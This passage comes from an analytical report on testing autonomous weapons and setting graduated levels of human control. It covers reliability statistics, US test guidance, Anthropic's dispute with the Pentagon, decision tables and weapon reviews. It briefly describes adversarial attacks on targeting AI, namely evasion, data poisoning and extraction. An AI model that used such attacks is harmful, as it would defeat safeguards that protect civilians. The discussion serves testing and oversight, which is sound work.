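When a pilot must approve each attack, a wrongful attack happens only if the software proposes the wrong object and the pilot accepts it. If the software proposes attacking one civilian vehicle in 100, and the pilot catches nine in ten of those errors, together they would attack one civilian vehicle in 1,000.

But testers can't assume that the pilot will catch nine in ten errors. The pilot may be looking at the same blurred image that misled the software, so both are likely to fail on the same vehicles. Automation bias makes this worse, because a pilot who has seen 300 good proposals may barely check the next one. Testers can measure how often the pilot catches an error only by testing the pilot and software together, with realistic workloads and some wrong proposals.

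The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the human and machine together. They must examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. Checking how well users predict the system is close to a direct test of predictability. A simple version would show crews a scene, ask them what the weapon will do, and compare their answers with what it does.

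Under graduated oversight, a supervised weapon's score can mislead because it includes the pilot's corrections. In the example, the weapon and pilot together attack one civilian vehicle in 1,000. An official might cite that record as a reason to stop asking for the pilot's approval, but without the pilot the rate would be one in 100. Before anyone loosens control, testers need a record of what the weapon chose before the pilot answered.

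### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon works correctly with probability *R* in each trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *R*ⁿ. A weapon that works 90 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten trials without a failure, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence of high reliability.

Testers want a test that an inadequate weapon would rarely pass. Call the confidence they want *C*. They then accept a chance of at most 1 − *C* that a weapon with reliability of only *R* gets through without a failure:

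*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because *R* is below 1, ln(*R*) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon is at least 99 per cent reliable takes 299 trials without a failure. The figure is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.07, rounded up to the next whole number.

If testers allow one failure, they add the chance of exactly one failure in *n* trials, and the condition becomes *R*ⁿ + *nR*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *R*) ≤ 1 − *C*. At 95 per cent confidence the two plans require:

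| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%, or adding any further nine, requires ten times as many trials.

In a test at 95 per cent confidence, a weapon at or below the required reliability would pass no more than one time in 20. Passing does not mean that the weapon has a 95 per cent chance of being reliable enough. A ministry that tested 20 designs, all just short of the standard, should expect about one to pass by luck.

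A test that allows no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent has only a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Its chance of passing the 473-trial plan, which allows one failure, is 92 per cent. But testers must choose the plan in advance. If they run 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, a poor weapon gets two chances to pass. If engineers correct the software after a failure, testers must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the weapon.

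Each kind of failure needs its own count of trials. If a weapon makes no errors over 299 vehicles but only 50 of them were civilian, the test shows about 94 per cent reliability at leaving civilian vehicles alone. Showing 99 per cent would take 299 civilian vehicles.

It also matters what testers treat as one trial. Suppose the munition passes 200 civilian vehicles on each mission and has shown 99.9 per cent reliability per vehicle in tests. If that is its true reliability, it still has an 18 per cent chance of selecting at least one as a target during the mission. To show that 99 per cent of missions would be free of such errors, testers need 299 missions without an error, in which the munition would pass nearly 60,000 vehicles.

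### Independent and representative trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of success in the next. It also assumes that they are representative, meaning that testers run them in the conditions in which troops will use the weapon, roughly in proportion to how often each condition occurs.

Weapons tests rarely meet either standard. A range has a limited number of target vehicles, so crews drive the same ones past the sensor repeatedly. Safety rules keep out crowds and ordinary traffic. Trials are grouped in the weeks when the range is free, so they share a season, weather and often operators.

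Suppose a team flies ten passes over each of 30 vehicles and records 300 successes. If software that recognises a vehicle once will recognise it every time, the other nine passes over each vehicle add no information. The team has in effect run 30 trials, which support a claim of 90 per cent reliability, rather than the 99 per cent that 300 independent trials would support. In real tests, repeated passes are usually partly independent, so testers should report how many different vehicles, places and days the total covers.

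The Department of Defense manual uses "independent" in another sense. It requires that the test data share no examples with the data used to build the software, and that testers keep the test data from the developers. The test data must also be representative of operations and include examples unlike those in training. Keeping the data secret stops developers from tuning the software to it, which is a serious problem with machine learning, but does not make the trials statistically independent. A secret set of 3,000 images from a single drone flight would meet the secrecy rule but amount to very few independent trials.

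### Rare events

The errors that matter most may be too rare for a test to find. To show that a weapon wrongly selects fewer than one civilian vehicle in 10,000, testers need 29,956 trials without an error.

Testing can also miss rare situations. If a convoy of ambulances crosses the search area on one mission in 500, a representative set of 299 test missions has a 55 per cent chance of never including one. The munition could then pass even if it would mistake every such convoy for a military column.

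Testers can stage rare situations and score them separately, but only the situations they think of. To combine the scores, they have to estimate how often each situation occurs in war, and that estimate may be little better than a guess. The manual requires test strategies to include modelling and simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. This makes many more trials practical, but testers then have to ask how faithful the simulation is.

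### Conditions unlike those tested

Engineers could often predict how older rule-based weapons would behave in untested cases by reasoning from the rules. This method is less reliable for weapons that use machine learning. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that "black box" components, whose inner workings people cannot readily interpret, lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, which would do poorly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

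Testing a weapon in every combination of conditions is impractical because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as fog or no fog and jamming or no jamming, make 1,024 combinations. Showing 90 per cent reliability in every one would take 29,696 failure-free trials. Combinatorial testing, a method the manual mentions, needs fewer trials because it covers interactions between conditions systematically. With ten two-setting conditions, as few as six well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. This is an efficient way to find faults that two conditions cause together, but one successful trial with fog and jamming doesn't show how reliable the weapon is in those conditions.

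Testers can at least record which conditions their tests did not cover. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test includes the combinations of features found in the operating environment. A munition might have passed tests in snow and tests against camouflage nets without ever being tested against snow-covered nets. A graduated scheme should not loosen human control where such gaps exist.

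### An enemy who adapts

The trial formula treats the next mission as another draw from the same pool, but an enemy can choose which cases the weapon faces. Suppose a weapon classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly and always fails on those with a certain pattern of reflective tape. It would score 99 per cent on a fair sample. If the enemy discovered the pattern and taped it onto every vehicle, the weapon would classify none of them correctly. Worse, an enemy who wanted to discredit the attacker could try to make civilian vehicles look like targets.

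The manual requires live fire testing to include attacks such as evasion, data poisoning, and interrogation and extraction. Evasion deceives the finished system with misleading inputs. Data poisoning corrupts the data developers use to train or test it. In interrogation and extraction, an enemy queries the system to draw out information it could use to plan the other attacks.

Tests in which a team of mock attackers tries to fool the weapon are valuable because they uncover weaknesses that engineers can repair, but they don't produce a reliability figure. If the team fails to fool the weapon in two weeks, that shows only what this team could do in that time with the access it had. A real enemy will have longer, and may capture a weapon to practise on. Testers should therefore report the team's time, skill and access next to the result, and should not include the result in the overall reliability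 percentage.

### Software updates

A retrained model may improve on average but become worse at something it used to do well. The manual notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Engineers may also have to compress or convert a model to run it on the weapon's computer, so the version in the weapon can behave differently from the version in the laboratory.

Strictly, each new version needs its own evidence. A military that updates its munition every month and wants to show 99 per cent reliability each time needs 299 fresh trials a month, or 3,588 a year. Rerunning old tests is cheaper and reveals abilities that the update has damaged, but developers gradually learn what the old tests contain, which makes good scores less informative. Some results may carry over if engineers can show that an update did not change the relevant part of the software, which is easier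 when they have kept critical code separate from the rest.

A weapon can also become less reliable without an update, because the enemy has bought new vehicles or the season has changed. This is called drift. The manual requires programme managers to plan for both cases by setting criteria for when a fielded weapon must be tested again. It requires test organisations to help detect drift promptly, and calls on them to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly.

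In a graduated scheme, the order that sets the level of control should name the software version. When the version changes, the weapon should return to closer supervision until testers have enough results for the new one. Commanders will dislike this, especially if the update fixes a known danger, and they may reasonably want to install it at once. They can do so and have a human approve attacks until those results are in.

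### US test guidance

The United States has fairly detailed public guidance on testing these weapons. According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks describe how to do it.

The manual, in force since December 2024, is the main binding document. It covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Testers must evaluate the AI model inside the complete weapon, along with the consequences of its errors. If a weapon contains several models, testers must consider each one and the combined result. The amount of testing depends on the risk.

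Guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental stage, when engineers and government testers look for faults while the design can still change. The one on autonomous systems, dated September 2025, recommends repeated testing throughout a weapon's life, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and "assurance cases", structured arguments that link each safety claim to evidence. It also includes task-based certification, which fits graduated oversight well because a weapon could qualify for one task and not another. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more generally.

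The manual sets no minimum reliability, number of trials or confidence level, and leaves those choices to each programme's test strategy. This is sensible up to a point, because a ship's gun and a munition over a town need different standards. But compliance with the manual therefore does not by itself show that a weapon is reliable enough for looser supervision. An official who wants to rely on a test has to read the strategy and find out what the programme counted as a failure.

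The manual also focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) until testers have mature procedures for them.

### The Pentagon's test office

The guidance depends on someone checking that programmes follow it. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this checking. The director's office oversees the tests of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

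In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He expected this to save $300 million a year, cut "bureaucratic overhead" and make the work more efficient, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee weapons. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The testing office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in 2024 and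 173 in 2025.

The next budget proposal, published in April 2026, went further and would cut funding for operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget table from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), lists $336.1 million for fiscal year 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for 2027.

Congress had already required the department to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Members of the armed services committees cited that law in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how weapons performed.

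Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to expand the office's work. In June 2026 it approved a draft defence bill that would also have the office ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing under those conditions is probably the most demanding kind, and it requires skilled people and time.

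These cuts matter particularly if good test results lead to looser human supervision. The armed service that wants the weapon and the company that sells it would then both gain from defining failure narrowly or testing in easy conditions. An independent office with enough staff to review the test plan is one of the few checks against this.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Reliability became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

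Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By fully autonomous weapons, Amodei means weapons that choose and attack their targets with no human involved. He does not reject them on principle and says they may prove critical to national defence, but he objects that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He adds that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on for the critical judgement that trained troops exercise, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

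According to Amodei, the Pentagon replied that it would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts. President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, and Hegseth argued in court that the company's restrictions could compromise operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges who accepted this argument cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

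Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that it would stop working when troops depended on it. A proper test would measure both risks, since a model could be too unreliable to choose targets and also too inclined to refuse. The Pentagon's demand also raised the question of whether a supplier or the military should decide when a weapon is reliable enough, which no test can answer.

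Amodei's argument fits graduated oversight better than a fixed minimum of human control, because it could in principle stop applying if models improved. But his statement includes no error rate, specific targeting task or standard for an acceptable result. Without those, the Pentagon could not know what it would have to show, and outsiders can't judge how far short the models fell.

Courts have so far disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which involved two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two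 votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

That litigation is about the government's power to blacklist a supplier, so it is unlikely to settle whether such models can choose targets reliably. Testers would have to determine that, but the Pentagon's operational test manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and so contains no procedure for doing it.

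## Grading the operating environment and setting the level of control

Tests show how often a weapon mistakes one kind of object for another, but the share of its attacks that will be wrongful engagements also depends on what it meets during the mission. To set a level of control, a military staff therefore has to grade the operating environment and combine that grade with the test results and the harm an error could do.

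### The same weapon in two places

Suppose that a munition recognises 95 per cent of real targets, mistakes 1 per cent of civilian objects for targets, and attacks whatever it takes for a target. Over many missions it examines 20,000 objects in each of two places:

| | Half the objects are targets | 1 in 200 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Civilian objects present | 10,000 | 19,900 |
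| Targets attacked | 9,500 | 95 |
| Civilian objects attacked | 100 | 199 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 1.0% | 67.7% |

The tested reliability is the same in both columns, but about one attack in 100 is wrong in the first environment and about two in three are wrong in the second.

To calculate this for any place, let π be the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the weapon recognises, and *q* the share of civilian objects that it mistakes for targets:

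share of attacks that are wrong = *q*(1 − π) / (*s*π + *q*(1 − π))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same reasoning to work out how many of the people flagged by a surveillance system are really suspects. This munition is 95 times as likely to attack a given target as a given civilian object. If the two are equally common, it makes 95 correct attacks for each wrong one, but if there are 199 civilian objects for each target, it makes 95 correct attacks for every 199 wrong ones. When one object in 96 is a target, half the attacks are wrong.

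The same problem occurs in other fields. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In a group where 17.3 per cent of defendants reoffended violently, 47 per cent of its warnings were correct. If the rate of violent reoffending were 2 per cent, a projected 8 per cent of warnings would be correct.

Making the munition better at recognising targets would hardly reduce the share of its attacks that are wrong. Even if it recognised every target in the second environment, 67 per cent of its attacks would still be wrong. Engineers would have to reduce false alarms instead, as *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) found for software that detects damaged buildings. To limit wrong attacks to 1 per cent where one object in 200 is a target, the munition could mistake no more than about one civilian object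 in 20,700 for a target. Testers would need some 62,000 error-free trials to show that with 95 per cent confidence.

A pilot who approves each attack helps more, but not enough. If the pilot rejected nine in ten of the false proposals and none of the true ones, 17 per cent of the attacks would still be wrong. A supervisor who can stop the munition might be enough in the first environment, but a person needs to choose the target in the second.

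### Features of the environment

Boulanin and colleagues grade an environment by how well users can predict, observe and control it, and by how much an enemy can interfere. Staff can judge these qualities from eight more concrete features, some of which affect how likely an error is and some how serious it would be.

Civilian objects that resemble targets lower the target share, and civilians near a real target may die even when the weapon identifies it correctly. One effect can be large where the other is small. For example, a town may contain few objects that a radar-seeking munition could mistake for a military radar but have hundreds of people living next to the real one.

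The type of target matters because some targets are more distinctive than others. Many more civilian objects look like an army truck than like a tank. People are the hardest type of target because they can surrender.

Clutter means anything that hides a target or resembles one, such as trees, wrecks and parked farm machinery. It can raise error rates above those measured in testing, so the staff should check that the tests included similar clutter.

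Jamming can cut the weapon's radio link. If it also blocks satellite navigation, the weapon may stray outside its permitted area. Communications have little effect on the chance of a first error unless someone checks each attack, but they determine whether anyone can prevent a second error. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

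Duration and area determine how many objects the weapon encounters and how out of date the staff's information becomes. If the munition passes ten civilian vehicles in five minutes, it has about a 10 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a target. If it passes 120 in an hour, the chance is 70 per cent. The number of attacks it can make limits how many of those mistakes become strikes.

Staff shouldn't average these features into one score, because a quiet road and clear weather don't offset a lost radio link if a school bus appears.

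### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers only safety, leaving aside legal and moral questions. The central measure is "damage potential", the damage a failing weapon could do before a human could correct it. This depends on the weapon's armament, ammunition supply, targets and surroundings, and on how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes.

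Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars. Suppose that all four use the same sensor and software, and share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has already chosen. The wrong object would have to be in its narrow field of view during that time.
- The Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is likelier to find a wrong object. It can hit only one, but its users may be unable to recall others already in the air.
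- A hypothetical drone searches just as widely but asks a person to approve each strike. If one strike goes wrong, that person can refuse the next.
- A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could go on attacking wrong objects until it ran out of missiles. It might fly for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

Scharre accepts that a human supervisor may notice a fault only after the first wrongful engagement. The supervisor's main value as a fail-safe is in limiting the harm that follows.

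The danger grows when a military uses many identical weapons, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. Testing had not revealed the problem.

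If a military launches 200 munitions that each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object, and their errors are independent, it should expect two wrong attacks. More than seven would occur in only about one in 1,000 such launches. If the errors instead come from one shared flaw with a 1 per cent chance of being triggered, each munition's reliability figure and the average number of wrong attacks stay the same, but one launch in 100 produces 200 wrong attacks.

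The main dispute about the argument is whether to judge autonomous weapons by their average error rate or by their worst failures. Scharre acknowledges that they might make fewer errors on average than weapons under human control. If so, someone who cares only about the average would prefer them, but someone who fears a mass failure that could start a war during a crisis would not. A graduated scheme can make the worst case less severe by limiting how many identical weapons are in the air at once and requiring a check of what the first few hit before the rest are launched.

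### A risk-based model

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method that the UN's climate science panel uses to assess climate risks. They intend it for international regulation, but a single state could follow the same steps:

1. Describe the risk under four headings. *Hazard* covers what could cause harm, such as the weapon's payload or its ability to learn. *Exposure* covers the people and things within reach. *Vulnerability* covers what makes them likelier to suffer, for example being unable to leave the area. *Response* covers measures that reduce the risk, such as remote shutdown.
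2. Examine how these factors interact, since one can set off another. Include outside pressures, such as politicians who want the weapon in service before testing is complete.
3. Rate the severity and likelihood of the harm, and find the result in a matrix.
4. Adjust the likelihood according to the strength of the evidence behind it.
5. Weigh the risk against the benefit of using the weapon, according to how much risk the community will accept.
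6. Decide whether the use is broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions or unacceptable.

Their illustrative matrix for the third step has four ratings:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
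| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

These bands are much too wide for weapons. A serious harm counts as negligible whether its chance of happening is 19 per cent or one in a million. Blanchard and colleagues describe the matrix as a starting point and mention refinements, including continuous scales with bands to show uncertainty.

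The fourth step is the most useful for a graduated scheme. If analysts put the chance of a targeting error in the lowest band but have only weak evidence, Blanchard and colleagues would let them treat it as equal to a risk one band higher that rests on strong evidence. A lack of testing, which would go unnoticed in many schemes, then raises the risk rating.

For the fifth step they borrow the "Weight Formula" of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

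*W* = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important a competing interest, such as national security, is in the particular case. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the weights the community gives to the principle and the interest in general. If those weights are equal, and the interference scores 4 and the interest 2, the result is 2. The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply real numbers because any they chose could seem arbitrary.

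The formula suits proportionality better than distinction, because proportionality requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Using it for distinction as well would imply that enough military advantage could justify directing an attack at civilians, which the law prohibits whatever the advantage.

### A decision table

The table below combines test results, environment and consequence. It applies only to weapons that target objects, and its thresholds are illustrative.

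The staff first calculate the expected share of wrong attacks from the tested error rates and the expected target share. They use the pessimistic end of each estimate, partly because, as Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn, even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. The staff then look for two warning signs:

- The setting is *unsteady* if traffic, weather or enemy interference could make the estimate wrong before anyone could respond.
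- The damage is *severe* if one wrong attack could kill many people, or if the weapons in the air could make several wrong attacks before anyone stopped them.

The levels are those of ICRAC's five-step scale, on which level 1 gives a human the most control.

| Expected share of wrong attacks | No warning sign | One warning sign | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | Level 4: a person can veto | Level 3: a person approves each attack | Level 2: a person chooses from proposed targets |
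| 2% to 20% | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1: a person deliberates about the target before any attack |
| Over 20%, or unknown | Level 2 | Level 1 | Do not use |
| Use limits | Area surveyed that day; up to 60 minutes | Same area; up to 20 minutes; one attack per order | Same area; up to 10 minutes; one attack per order, on an object under live observation |

The munition in the worked example could operate at level 4 where half the objects are targets, if there were no warning signs. Where one in 200 is a target, it could operate at level 2 at best.

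A ship's gun on the open sea would normally qualify for level 4. In a busy strait, whether it qualifies depends on the target description. If the gun fires only at objects too fast to be civilian, nearby ferries and airliners barely affect the target share. The staff should therefore count only the objects that could match the description.

States that want a fixed minimum of human control can still use the table. A state persuaded by Sharkey's case against levels 3 and 4 would replace both with level 2. Circumstances could then require tighter control, but no test result could reduce it below level 2.

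### Use limits in place of live supervision

A weapon that has lost its radio link is at level 5, which is not in the table. People disagree about whether use limits can ever justify operating at that level.

One argument for use limits is that supervision at the last moment is not enough. CNA concluded from its studies of recent military operations that focusing narrowly on the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians. Decisions about where and when to use the weapon come earlier and may prevent more harm.

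Wood gives the example of a fully autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench, operating only in that trench and only for a short time. An army may shell a purely military position without making a new judgement about each shell, and Wood says the same reasoning arguably covers the autonomous weapon. The comparison is weaker if the soldiers in the trench surrender, because a gun crew who see a white flag can cease fire, but nobody can call off a weapon that is out of contact. Boulanin and colleagues would require human supervision or approval here because the targets are people.

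They are more open to unsupervised attacks on objects, but they say that with current technology, weapons can be used safely without direct supervision only in settings that users know in advance and can predict or control, where nothing is ambiguous and the enemy cannot use decoys.

Landmines show how such limits can fail. Armies put up fences and warning signs to keep civilians away from minefields, but a fence protects people only while someone maintains it. Boulanin and colleagues report that these measures proved ineffective, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

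A cautious scheme could therefore let limits on use replace live supervision under three conditions. The weapon must attack only objects. No civilians, and no civilian objects that could match the target description, can be within its reach during the flight. It must disable itself when its time runs out or it loses track of its position. "Reach" here should mean how far the weapon could travel if its navigation failed, because the boundary set in its software may fail.

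### A borderline case: a depot beside a road

Suppose a unit wants to send one munition to attack armoured vehicles at a depot on the edge of a town. The munition has the error rates from the worked example, carries one small warhead and would search for 20 minutes. The depot holds 40 armoured vehicles, and about 120 civilian vehicles will pass on the road outside.

The munition would recognise 38 of the 40 armoured vehicles and mistake an average of 1.2 civilian vehicles for targets. About 3 per cent of the objects it marks would therefore be civilian, which puts the mission in the middle row. The damage is limited, but the setting is unsteady because the traffic could change and the enemy is jamming radio signals nearby. The unit needs level 2 control but can't guarantee it if the jamming cuts the link.

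The unit proposes to confine the search to the depot's walled yard, where there are only 12 supply trucks besides the armoured vehicles. This would lower the expected share of wrong attacks to about 0.3 per cent. The setting is still unsteady because of the jamming, so the table requires level 3 and a working link. Limits on use cannot replace the link, because the trucks may have civilian drivers and a munition that lost its navigation could reach the road.

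The commander could reasonably object that this rules out a strike with about one chance in 300 of choosing the wrong vehicle. If the unit shells the depot instead, more civilians may die. This is a serious objection to using any table that covers one weapon in isolation. The scheme should let an official outside the operation approve an exception if the realistic alternative is worse, and require them to record the comparison. The unit could also send an aircraft to relay the signal, or wait for the trucks to leave and use a munition that can navigate without satellites.

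### When conditions change during a mission

At the end of a factory shift, 1,000 civilian vehicles might pass the depot in those 20 minutes. The munition would mistake an average of ten of them for targets, raising the expected share of wrong attacks from 3 to 21 per cent. The required level of control would change from 2 to 1, even though the weapon and the depot were the same. Wood similarly argues that a sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour.

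The order should therefore state which changes end the permission to attack. The weapon can easily detect some of them. If planners expected it to detect 160 vehicles and it has already counted 300, their estimate of the share that are targets is probably wrong, and the weapon should stop attacking until a person has looked at the scene. Observers can watch for other changes, such as a crowd gathering or troops surrendering.

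Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision while travelling than while armed and searching for targets. But they warn that an enemy can force a change in the level of supervision by jamming the communications link. If a munition needs approval for each attack but attacks freely once it loses contact, the enemy in effect decides whether a human controls it. Either such a weapon should hold fire when the link fails, as Bell recommends, or planners should grade the whole mission as unsupervised.

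Scharre would consider an exception that lets an uncrewed vehicle use limited, proportionate force to defend itself after losing contact. A state that adopts this exception should restrict it to defense against incoming munitions where possible, because a vehicle that fires at whatever seems to threaten it chooses new targets when nobody can check them.

### Who sets the thresholds

A table like this one requires someone to decide what share of wrong attacks is tolerable, which is a question of values, and others to estimate what the share will be.

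Blanchard and colleagues want the tolerable level to come from discussion in a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the international community that would have to agree. Until such a forum exists, national governments will set the thresholds, and they should publish them so that outsiders can object.

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Shanahan (2024), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, sorts military AI into five tiers. The top tier is for weapons with excessive risks, such as AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Below it are tiers for high-risk and medium-risk weapons, then two for decision-support software. The tiers could determine how senior an official must be to accept a given risk. They are less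 useful for setting supervision on a particular mission, because they depend mostly on the type of weapon.

Shanahan also explains that US commanders assess "risk to mission" and "risk to force", meaning the chance of failure and the danger to their own and allied troops. Neither includes civilians, whose protection is covered by the legal advice commanders receive at the same time. Thresholds based only on those two risks would leave out harm to civilians, the main reason for supervising the weapon.

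The people who want to use a weapon should not be the only ones estimating its risk. Scharre recalls physicist Richard Feynman's finding, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. In a graduated scheme, testers should supply the error rates, and intelligence staff should supply the target share. The commander should be allowed to tighten the resulting level of control but not loosen it.

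### False precision

Critics can fairly object that such a table makes guesses look like measurements. The expected share of wrong attacks depends on how many civilian objects will be present, which nobody knows exactly. If staff expect one object in 10 to be a target, the formula gives 9 per cent wrong attacks for the munition in the worked example. If only one in 50 is a target, the share is 34 per cent.

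Weighted scores have an even weaker basis. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control over cyber weapons. It weights understanding the system and predicting its behavior at 0.25 each, the ability to override it at 0.30, and having time to intervene and auditing decisions afterwards at 0.10 each. The paper calls these weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that establishes them. If each part ran from 0 to 1, a weapon that nobody could override could still score 0.70 out of 1.

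People also misjudge small probabilities. Scharre notes that a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces sounds safe, but it would mean hundreds of such attacks in a campaign with millions of encounters. The staff should report the expected number of wrong attacks across the whole campaign as well as the rate.

A deeper version of the objection is that numbers are the wrong basis for these decisions. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that IHL requires humans to make qualitative judgements about a particular attack. The table cannot replace those judgements. A commander who expects excessive civilian harm must refuse the attack even if the table would allow it.

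Officers would still be guessing without the numbers. An officer who feels that a town is safe enough is assuming something about how many of its vehicles are civilian, and nobody can check that assumption unless the officer states it. The better remedy is to record a range for each estimate and apply the tighter level of control whenever the range crosses a threshold. If the target share is between one in ten and one in 50, the munition belongs in the bottom row.

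## Reviewing the weapon before it is fielded

Before a commander can set a level of control for a weapon, the state must decide that its forces may use it. States make that decision in a weapon review, which a 1977 treaty requires most of them to hold. The United States never ratified the treaty but carries out legal reviews as a matter of policy. It also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

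### The legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains many of the IHL rules on attacks. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

More than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not. The US military has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. The ICRC argues that every state needs to review its weapons in practice, because a state that hasn't examined a weapon cannot know whether using it would break the law. Lawyers still dispute whether customary law obliges non-members to do so.

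A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it, so a country that buys a loitering munition already in service elsewhere still has to review it. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews advises against simply adopting the seller's conclusions.

Reviewers usually work through these questions:

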